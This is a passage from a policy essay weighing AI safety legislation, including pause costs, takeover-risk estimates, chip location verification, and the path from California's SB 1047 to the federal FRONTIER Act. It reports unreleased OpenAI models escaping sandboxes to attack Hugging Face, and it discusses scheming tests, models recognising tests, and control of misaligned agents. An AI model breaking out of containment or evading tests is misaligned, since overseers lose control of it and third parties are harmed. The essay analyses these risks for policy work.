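Readers of the announcement questioned whether openness is wise. One argued that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and then controlling the big data centres would no longer help. He proposed making it a crime to spread such ideas and permanently stationing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. An author of the plan replied that limits on what researchers may say would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Another reader noted that secrecy might also cause the agreement to collapse, because if both governments knew the efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

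Another objection to Plan A is that it lacks a procedure for settling disputes. Suppose American inspectors concluded that a data centre in Shenzhen was training a new model, and China said the centre was only serving customers. Without prior agreement on who would examine the evidence, how quickly, and what would happen meanwhile, the United States would have to choose between tolerating a possible violation and ending the agreement. A false alarm could then restart the race. The MIRI draft has an executive council, but its first two members would be the United States and China, the most likely parties to a dispute. The council could easily deadlock unless they gave it a way to resolve such cases.

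### China, abuse and cost

The most common objection to an American pause is that it would let China take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on how long the pause lasts and how many companies it covers. If the American lead is six months and every American company stopped, a pause as long as OpenAI's 11 days would use up about 6 per cent of it. A 45-day order would use up a quarter, and a final order straight after it would bring the total to about three-quarters. But the FRONTIER Act would suspend one company's model at a time. Google and Anthropic could continue while OpenAI stopped, so the country would lose much less time than OpenAI.

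The objection to an open-ended national halt is very strong, and Scher and colleagues largely accept it, which is why they want an agreement that includes China. Some people would still use part of the lead for safety work, arguing that a lead is useful only if the country that has it can control what it builds. That argument supports a pause of a few months with a definite plan for the time, but not stopping alone and hoping that China follows.

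A president could also use a shutdown power for private ends. He might punish a company for its models' opinions, as the Cato Institute fears, or spare a friendly company that deserved a shutdown order. As an example of presidential intervention in the industry, Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate the chief executive they had been preparing to remove. The FRONTIER Act has fairly good protections against wrongful orders, since the secretary would have to justify each one and send Congress a copy. It would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act is more open to abuse because its orders have no time limit. Neither bill does much about a secretary who ignores a real danger.

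The cost of a pause depends on what stops. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle wastes $4.8 million a day, or about $53 million over 11 days. Shutting down a popular product would cost far more. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so paying the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day would cost it less than complying. The fine alone might not persuade the company, though the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order. Customers would also lose work, and users of a medical or transport system might be physically harmed. A halt lasting decades would also forgo any cures and inventions that the undeveloped models would have produced.

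### What ordinary security justifies

Lieu argues for his bill largely on ordinary grounds. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he pointed to unauthorised hacks of other companies. CFO Dive quotes him on AI systems that carry out financial transactions, control transport and take part in cyber operations. A bank or a railway could want a dependable off switch for these reasons without believing that AI might take over. The power to switch off a faulty system therefore passes the removal test, as does most of the Kill Switch Act. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, already supports giving government the authority to halt the deployment of models, but only cites models that pose catastrophic risks.

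Incident response can also justify stopping a training run. If an agent in training breaks into another company's database, the victim will want the run stopped whatever it thinks about superintelligence. But this justifies a pause only until the developer fixes the flaw that let the agent out. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days because the company was fixing its sandboxes. A halt that lasted until researchers could reliably control superintelligent systems would still have to be justified by catastrophic risk.

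Scher and colleagues suggest that people who don't fear an AI takeover might support a long halt because of mass unemployment, war or misuse. But a halt to training would serve some of these interests poorly. Employers could go on replacing workers with existing models, so a union would get more from rules on dismissals or retraining. People who live near a planned data centre want to stop its construction, and a company can meet that demand by training its next model in another state. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. It is unclear how many of the voters who oppose the data centres would also support a pause.

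Chip tracking has a stronger case apart from catastrophic risk. Members of Congress from both parties want tighter controls on sales to China, and in November they were trying to add them to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Inspectors could one day use the same location records to enforce an international halt. For now, the people who want chip tracking are trying to keep China behind, and many would oppose an agreement that also stopped American training.

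## How much risk reduction depends on these provisions

If Congress passed all the shared measures, such as chip tracking, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, the risk of catastrophe would probably fall, but less than if it also passed the five provisions. How much less matters to anyone deciding whether to fight for a licence or settle for measures that already have supporters.

### A share that depends on the order

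One way to express the gap is as a share, S:

S = (risk with shared measures only − risk with both) / (risk with neither − risk with both)

The share of risk reduction that depends on the catastrophe-specific provisions is the reduction they add once the shared measures are in place, divided by the total reduction from both kinds of measure.

Take four invented figures for the chance of a catastrophe:

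| | No catastrophe-specific provisions | All five provisions |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared measures** | 45% | 30% |
| **Shared measures** | 38% | 19% |

Together the measures lower the risk from 45 to 19 per cent, a drop of 26 percentage points. The shared measures alone lower it by 7 points, and adding the five provisions lowers it by another 19, so S is 19/26, or 73 per cent.

The answer changes if the five provisions come first. They then lower the risk from 45 to 30 per cent, which is 15 of the 26 points, or 58 per cent of the total reduction. The shared measures lower it by the other 11 points. In this example the two kinds of measure reinforce each other, and 4 of the 26 points appear only when a country has both. For instance, an employee's tip to a regulator that a company is hiding a dangerous model is more useful if the regulator can stop the company from using the model.

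Which kind of measure deserves credit for those 4 points can't be determined by arithmetic. Splitting them evenly gives the five provisions 17 points, or 65 per cent. But 73 per cent fits the political situation better, because shared measures are easier to pass and legislators will probably adopt them first.

S also does not measure the size of the danger. It is 73 per cent whether the provisions remove 19 of 26 points or 0.19 of 0.26.

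### Greenblatt's five levels of effort

Nobody has measured the four risks in the formula. The best-known estimates of anything similar come from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who described five levels of effort in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025).

| Plan | Political will | Room for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
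| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to use up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little support from its managers | Whatever the team can do with limited computing power |
| E | Almost none | Almost none, so the priority is to create political will |

In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, about 45 per cent under Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, and 75 per cent under Plan E. On those figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84 per cent.

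He has since become less optimistic. In 2026 he put the risk under Plan A at about 19 per cent and left Plan D at about 45 per cent, so moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove 58 per cent of the risk. The new figures use somewhat different definitions, which match those in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of a US–China slowdown that he helped write. He also thinks a near-ideal Plan A would have roughly half the risk of an ordinary one, so the risk depends heavily on how competently governments carry out the plan.

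These estimates are one researcher's judgements about what would happen if the world tried more or less hard. They don't measure the effects of the five provisions, despite the match with the first and last figures in the invented example. Plan A includes years of extra safety research and officials who care about the result. A law that lets a regulator stop training might produce neither. Managers who took the danger seriously might also follow much of Plan C without any law. For someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimates, 26 points is therefore closer to a ceiling on what the provisions could achieve than to a forecast.

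Greenblatt's co-authors disagree with him about the level of risk. Eli Lifland's estimates, which Hamamoto (2026) relays in *What Is AI 2040?*, imply a takeover risk of 75 per cent under Plan D and 28 per cent under Plan A. His Plan D figure is 30 points higher than Greenblatt's, a larger gap than the 26 points by which Greenblatt expects the move to Plan A to reduce the risk. The two agree much more closely on the proportion of risk that the move would remove, which is 63 per cent for Lifland and 58 per cent for Greenblatt.

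Lifland's figures are more useful for judging the provisions because he separates domestic regulation from an international agreement. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

| Plan, if a government or company attempts it from early 2029 | Time from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover | Takeover risk |
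|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% |
| C+: domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 55% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% |

Lifland estimates that moving from Plan C to Plan C+ adds about five months and lowers the risk by 5 points, and that moving from Plan C+ to Plan A adds another four and a half years and lowers it by another 27 points. If these estimates are roughly right, adopting the five provisions only in the United States would provide only a small part of the protection available, and most of the rest would depend on an ability to pause that also covered China.

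That version is also the least likely. Hamamoto cites the scenario's estimates of a 3 to 15 per cent chance for Plan A and a 25 to 50 per cent chance for Plan D. Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that people should work mainly on Plans C and D. If Plan D has a 40 per cent chance, reducing the risk under it by one percentage point would lower the overall risk by 0.4 points. On Greenblatt's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by only 0.26 points. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the safety community had concentrated too much on optimistic situations, when much of the risk lies in desperate ones.

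### Shlegeris's list

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, used to think misalignment could be solved only with some brilliant new insight. He now thinks a company could get rid of most of the problem by doing about 40 things, none of which seems very hard. This probably applies to AI near human level, not to superintelligence. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these things companies will have the time or willingness to do.

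*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes what such measures might look like in a careless company. Ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment, and the managers tolerate them as long as that is easier than firing them. Shlegeris imagines the ten having about 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Whatever they introduce must use few resources and not get in anyone's way, since other teams would remove a safeguard that slowed their work. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially.

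Several readers of the essay were doubtful. One argued that almost anything useful affects other people's work, because safety staff have to ask busy colleagues for information and change systems that barely function. He thought ten ordinary safety researchers would get closer to 0.3 per cent of the computing power. He accepted, as a partial exception, that the ten could afterwards review what internal models had done, without delaying the work. Others pointed out that the company could stop hiring people who raise such concerns, or move its most dangerous project to a small group that excluded them.

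The five provisions would reduce risk much less if companies carried out the list voluntarily. In the invented example, if the 40 measures removed 20 of the 26 avoidable points, the provisions could remove at most 6 more. If companies ignored the list, a law requiring them to follow it would achieve most of what all five provisions could, and it would cost far less than a pause.

Shlegeris's view therefore supports the less burdensome provisions. Inspectors who oversee internal deployment could ask whether a company monitors its agents and whether the monitoring works, and the answers might embarrass managers into giving the ten employees a budget. His list gives much less reason to want a compute-triggered licence or a long halt, at least until AI is well beyond human level.

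### If misuse is the larger danger

Everything so far concerns misalignment, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes. This is only one of four areas of severe risk listed in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The others are misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm; mistakes, in which a system causes harm unintentionally; and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, companies and systems.

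Someone can believe misuse is the most likely route to catastrophe without any theory about the goals of AI systems. People who want to kill large numbers of strangers already exist, and only one group of them has to succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to make biological weapons and failed largely for lack of skill. A model that supplied the missing skill would be dangerous even if it followed every instruction. It would also need less ability than a model that could take over the world, so this danger would probably arrive first.

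Shared measures provide most of the protection against this threat. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous virus. Developers can guard their models' weights and test whether a model helps with weapons, as security agencies already want. To illustrate the effect on S with more invented figures, suppose that the risk of catastrophic misuse is 10 per cent, that shared measures would stop 80 per cent of the attacks, and that the five provisions, acting independently, would stop half of the attacks that reached them.

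- With shared measures only, the risk is 2 per cent.
- With the five provisions only, it is 5 per cent.
- With both, it is 1 per cent.

S is then (2 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 11 per cent. If the five provisions came first, they would account for 5 of the 9 points, or 56 per cent. The two kinds of measure are substitutes in this case, so whichever comes first accounts for most of the reduction.

For someone who worries about both dangers, the overall figure depends on how much of the avoidable risk comes from each. If the two risks simply add up, and w is the share of the avoidable risk that comes from loss of control, then

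S = 73% × w + 11% × (1 − w)

| Share of avoidable risk from loss of control | S |
|---|---|
| 90% | 67% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 10% | 17% |

Two people could agree about the effect of every law and still disagree about whether the five provisions are essential, if one expects an AI takeover and the other a man-made plague. Daniel Kokotajlo is much more worried about a takeover. In the interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he ranked loss of control first among five problems and misuse by weak actors last. He thinks such misuse is mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage over defenders.

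The misuse-first position also assumes that governments will adopt the shared measures, but American policy on DNA screening suggests they may not. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned screening, and hardly anyone objects to it in principle, but by the summer of 2026 no law required it. Until the shared measures are in place, the 56 per cent figure is more relevant than the 11 per cent figure.

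Mistakes and structural risks affect S differently. Ordinary reliability tests and incident reports, which many customers want, already deal with many mistakes. Structural risks include a race between countries and the concentration of power in one company, which Kokotajlo ranks second. A limit on automated research would help limit that concentration by making it harder for one company to get far ahead, but a licence might make it worse by keeping competitors out.

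### If a takeover is unlikely

Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, takes the prospect of superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. He worries that governments in a hurry will base rules on the wrong idea of the problem, and that these rules will be very hard to remove. He also thinks the US government is incompetent and self-serving enough to make light regulation the safer choice. If he is right, the early versions of the five provisions would cost money and might also block better ones.

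Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject the view of AI behind most estimates of takeover risk. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They expect hospitals, banks and armies to adopt AI only as fast as institutions change, however fast the models improve. These institutions will also try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so an unreliable system should fail long before it holds much power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from many kinds of failure. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because society would then depend on those companies and be more fragile if one of them failed.

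The attack on Hugging Face counts somewhat against one step in this argument. OpenAI gave unreleased models enough freedom to attack another company, so unproven systems can evidently have a good deal of power inside the companies that build them. But OpenAI regained control and the damage was limited, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

If they are right, S can be negative. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent with neither kind of measure and 0.7 per cent with shared measures only, but licences concentrate AI in so few hands that adding the five provisions raises it to 0.8 per cent. Then S is (0.7 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or minus 50 per cent, and the provisions would undo a third of the risk reduction from the shared measures.

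People who fear a takeover often reply that even a small reduction in the chance of human extinction is worth a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to derive them from. That objection also applies to Greenblatt's 45 per cent, and it is a good reason not to treat his number as a measurement. But it doesn't show that the risk is low, and legislators still have to act on some view of the risk.

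Some supporters of a slowdown accept that it makes sense only if superintelligence is close. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that people who doubt superintelligence is close should not want Plan A and should say so plainly. He finds their case unconvincing, including the comparison with radiologists, who kept their jobs despite earlier predictions that AI would replace them.

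A slowdown could also increase the risk if it broke down. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses this objection, which proponents of the objection call "dry tinder". Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement failed, the race would restart with far more of it and go much faster. The reply is that speed may not be the main cause of the risk, and that researchers would by then know more about how to align AI. Plan A would also have governments destroy the newer data centres if the deal collapsed.

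A reply on behalf of the scenario's team puts the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at around 50 per cent, so the objection is serious. The lower someone thinks the risk is without a slowdown, the less a failed deal can raise it before the attempt stops being worthwhile. The following examples use that 50 per cent chance of failure, but their other figures are invented. If the risk is 45 per cent without a slowdown and 10 per cent under a deal that holds, the attempt is worthwhile as long as a failed deal leaves the risk below 80 per cent. If those two risks are instead 10 and 2 per cent, a failed deal must leave the risk below 18 per cent.

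### Provisions that need each other

The five provisions also depend on one another, which a single figure for the whole package doesn't show. A test for scheming reduces risk only if someone acts on the result, and the power to stop a model helps little if officials don't know which model to stop.

Suppose that without tests, people recognise 10 per cent of dangerous models in time, and that with tests they recognise 60 per cent. A company acting alone withdraws half of the models that it knows to be dangerous. If the government can order a withdrawal, the figure rises to 90 per cent. The share of dangerous models that someone stops in time is then:

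| | No legal power to stop a model | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| **No tests** | 5% | 9% |
| **Tests** | 30% | 54% |

The power alone adds 4 points and the tests alone add 25, but together they add 49. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the assumption that a company will sometimes act on a bad result voluntarily. Tests are therefore worth having even if Congress never grants the power. The power is worth much less if there are no tests or if models can recognise them.

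Licensing also depends on tests, because regulators need a basis for refusing a licence. Limits on automated research depend on oversight of internal deployment, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on work they know nothing about. A pause depends on almost all the other provisions. Officials would have to track chips to confirm that training had stopped and test models to decide when it could restart.

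How much a pause reduces risk also depends on what happens during it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes advice by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, the company should keep going until its models can take over AI research and safety research, rather than stop as soon as it feels uneasy. It should then use most of its remaining lead to make those models trustworthy. Models at that stage can do much more safety work in a month than they could a year earlier. Control might fail before the company gets there. Greenblatt and Larsen consider stopping earlier in that case, but they think that accepting some risk of losing control at the early stages probably keeps the overall risk lowest, because it leaves more time to make the later models trustworthy. Even if the company follows this plan, a misaligned takeover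 is "arguably the most likely outcome".

For a company in that position, the value of a pause also depends on security, which is a shared measure. If the leader has a six-month lead but a rival steals its weights, it loses much of that time. The roadmap notes an exception if Chinese developers progress mainly by copying leaked American models, because a slowdown in the United States then slows them too and shrinks the lead very little. Kokotajlo likewise thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress largely follows American progress.

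A plan that needs every one of many conditions to hold is fragile. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends and points out that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each of the eight independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 43 per cent. A plan is more reliable when one safeguard can work even if another fails. If inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of discovering a hidden model and employees independently have a 50 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 80 per cent chance that officials hear about it.

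Some of the shared measures also help make the catastrophe-specific ones workable. Kokotajlo's list of near-term steps includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection, more AI expertise in government and a limit on how much computing power companies can use for research. Only the last is catastrophe-specific. A senator who votes for the first three because of smuggling, fraud or poor public administration lowers the risk a little straight away and makes a later pause easier to enforce.

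## Second justifications and legislative bargains

A senator who dismisses catastrophic risk can still vote for a measure that reduces it. She may want the measure for another reason, which gives it a second justification, or she may accept it in a bargain for something else. With either strategy, advocates do not need to change her mind about AI, but they are limited in what they can ask of her.

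### Real overlap and relabelling

Whittlestone wrote her essay after official enthusiasm for AI safety had faded. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but by early 2025 the series had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. One of her responses is to take officials' level of interest as given and look for policies that also serve goals they already have.

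She gives three examples. Governments that want growth could support protective technologies, such as AI that helps develop vaccines against engineered viruses. They could get better at monitoring AI, which would also help them spot useful applications and foreign threats. They could prepare for emergencies, since an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure would be very costly even if it didn't threaten anyone's survival.

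None of these examples is one of the five provisions, though a government institute that monitors AI could also run tests for scheming. But a minister who funded the institute to spot commercial trends would have little reason to protect those tests if its budget shrank.

Whittlestone rejects false pretences as a matter of integrity, and Leicht thinks they also don't work. He imagines a head of "AI security" asking Congress for the same restrictions he requested as head of "AI safety". Congress would notice, and "security sounds great to Republicans" would not be an adequate explanation. Leicht argues that advocates have to give up some of their demands to win a new party's support. He adds that tacking secure data centres and tougher export controls on to the old list had not won that support.

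Advocates can check whether an overlap is real by asking if they could tell a partner all their reasons for wanting a measure and still keep the partner's vote.

### Chip location verification

Chip location verification, which Whittlestone doesn't mention, fits her advice well because the records that expose smuggling to China could also help inspectors enforce a pause.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Lau and colleagues report that the Act was one of four bills behind the November push to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, and that House leaders of both parties supported that push in some form.

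One common design relies on how fast a signal can travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures the time t that this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ 200,000 × t/2

If a server in Singapore gets the signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler therefore can't make a distant chip look close. A slow reply proves much less. A congested network can delay a message from a nearby chip, so an honest owner can sometimes look suspicious.

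For a pause, this would supply only part of what inspectors need.

| What inspectors of a pause need | What chip location verification supplies |
|---|---|
| A register of chips | Much of it, for new American-designed chips sold abroad |
| A warning when chips move | Yes, as long as the chips keep answering |
| Hardware that resists tampering | A start, because each chip has to protect its key |
| Evidence of what the chips are doing | Nothing |
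| Coverage of chips in the United States | Nothing, if the rule applies only to exports |
| Coverage of Chinese-made chips | Nothing |
| Results that other governments can check | Nothing without an agreement to share them |

The most serious gap in location checks is that they don't show what the chips are doing. A data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 chips would report the same location whether it was serving customers or training a forbidden model. Location checks would therefore mainly help inspectors find hidden data centres.

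The measure's justification could also make an agreement harder to reach. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, citing American calls for tracking features. A check that reports to the Commerce Department looks like surveillance to Beijing. The two governments might need to redesign it, perhaps with servers that both could inspect, before either would accept it as proof that the other had stopped.

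### How legislators trade

Logrolling means trading votes. Each legislator supports something the other wants, usually because each cares more about their own proposal than about the other's. Suppose three legislators value two proposals as follows:

| | Legislator A | Legislator B | Legislator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI developers | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| One national set of AI rules | −2 | +5 | −2 |
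| Both together | +3 | +3 | −4 |

On its own, each proposal would lose by two votes to one. If A and B agree to support both, both pass. The three legislators together gain 2 points, but C loses 4 and so has a strong reason to oppose the deal. If each proposal took 4 points from C instead of 2, A and B would still make the trade, although it would leave the three worse off overall.

A trade is also risky if the two votes come at different times, because whoever gets their proposal first may not keep their promise to vote for the other. Legislators can avoid this by putting both proposals in one bill.

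Advocates have no votes in the legislature, but they can offer to endorse a bill or drop their opposition to it. Of the possible offers, AI companies have most wanted pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Supporters can also get a bill passed by removing the clauses that burden its opponents most, as happened in California.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they emphasised transparency in their report the next year. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the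 veto.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop training and shut down every copy they control | None |
| Unacceptable models | No use or release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except use for training and testing | Developers explain how they decide |
| Safety plan | Written before training starts; an edited version made public | Published and followed |
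| Internal use | Covered by the ban on unacceptable models | Covered by the plan and by confidential risk summaries |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who could train a covered model, and be able to cut them off | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
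| Public computing service | Planned | Planned |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The duties that came closest to stopping a model were dropped. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down before they began training it, and its rule for cloud providers would have created another way to halt a run if the developer refused. Together these duties would have made a pause technically possible in California, though no state official would have had a general power to order one. Neither law contained a licence that officials could refuse or a limit on automated research.

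Oversight of internal deployment carried over from SB 1047 to SB 53 better than the other provisions did. SB 53 replaced the ban with disclosure, but it also requires developers to report models that deceive them, which is more specific about scheming than anything in SB 1047. SB 53 kept testing in the form of assessments that developers conduct themselves, against thresholds they set.

SB 53's lower cost to companies explains its success better than its public computing service and whistleblower protection do, because SB 1047 had both of those too. For a training run that cost $140 million, SB 1047's maximum fine would have started at $14 million and risen to $42 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. But the academics' report had also given Newsom a reason to sign, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving SB 1047 only cautious approval. Two bills are too few to show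 how much each factor mattered.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered a more explicit trade in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026. They published it for comment before introducing a bill.

The draft's duties would have applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office adds that the commerce secretary could have set minimum standards by rule. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes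 new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also have formally authorized the government's testing centre, which Congress has never done, and given it $100 million a year for three years.

In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still have regulated how people use AI, and applied general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. But the five provisions mostly concern development.

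Accounts differ on what would have happened to existing state safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, relayed a statement from Trahan's office that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Both may describe the same plan, in which a federal version of the duties would take over from the state ones.

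### Why safety groups refused

The advocacy group ARI opposed the draft. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, its president, Brad Carson, argued that state lawmakers had protected families while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attempt but wanted states to keep leading. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

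Unions and state politicians had their own reasons. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said it would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but refused to give up state authority. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). They expected companies to use the clause against laws it was meant to spare. One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that three years was "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

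The draft's expiry date strengthened the groups' case. After three years, the federal transparency and audit duties would have lapsed along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them. States that had stopped writing safety laws in 2026 would then have had to start again when models were several generations more capable.

Companies had a reasonable case for pre-emption, the other side of the trade. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from certain states. CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

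In *The Flood*, Leicht thinks the refusal was a serious mistake, though not an unreasonable one. He describes the draft as a national, more enforceable version of the most ambitious state laws, and its safety gains as unmistakably real. In his account, the groups refused for tactical reasons. They believed they would get a better deal if they waited, and they had joined a very broad alliance against pre-emption that included unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists. Most of its members would never trade state powers for rules on frontier AI.

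ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that linked pre-emption to murders and school shootings and, according to Leicht, did not mention the draft's safety rules. One ended with a vigil for dead children. Leicht, who admits that he liked the draft, thinks it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that the next politician who considers an unusual compromise on AI safety will expect the same treatment. He proposes a wider range of safety groups, some of them free to make deals that others reject.

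Suppose the draft was worth 6 points to a safety group after subtracting the harm from pre-emption, and a later bill without that harm would be worth 10. Waiting makes sense if the later bill's chance of becoming law is more than 60 per cent of the draft's chance. If Leicht is right that the draft had almost no chance, the groups gave up very little by refusing it, and most of the harm from refusing is to future deals.

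### How the draft became the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. In a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, who supported both texts, credited input from researchers, experts and civil society with producing the new version.

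The new bill would reach companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Its main duties would apply to companies that, over three years, had at least $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Audits would become yearly, and the largest developers would also need a permanent outside verifier. Developers would have to cover internal use in their safety plans and report the risks from it, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

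Pre-emption became narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explained in July that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The U.S. House of Representatives text would give developers a year to publish their federal safety plans, so immediate pre-emption could leave a long gap.

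On 19 November Trahan published a summary of another version, which would set a minimum standard and override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Officials or courts would still have to compare laws that protect people in different ways. For example, if a state required monthly incident reports but no audits, and federal law required yearly audits but less frequent reports, it would be unclear which was more protective.

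So far, then, the groups have been right that the terms would improve. Their refusal may have helped, but the attack on Hugging Face and the Democratic victories in November probably mattered more. The better terms also give companies less reason to support the bill, because a company that must obey a federal law and still meet stricter rules in New York gains little from the trade. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and without Republican votes the new version can't get through the Senate or survive a veto.

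### When a rule loses its rationale

Both strategies face the objection that legislators who never accepted the main reason for a rule will abandon it when it becomes inconvenient.

American chip policy is evidence of this. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, putting sales ahead of the security reasons for restricting them. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

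Chip location verification is especially exposed to such a change. A pause would need it most if relations between the United States and China had improved enough for them to agree to one. But the United States might then also relax its export controls, and supporters of the controls would lose their reason for tracking chips. Advocates of a pause would have to defend the system on the catastrophic-risk grounds they had avoided earlier.

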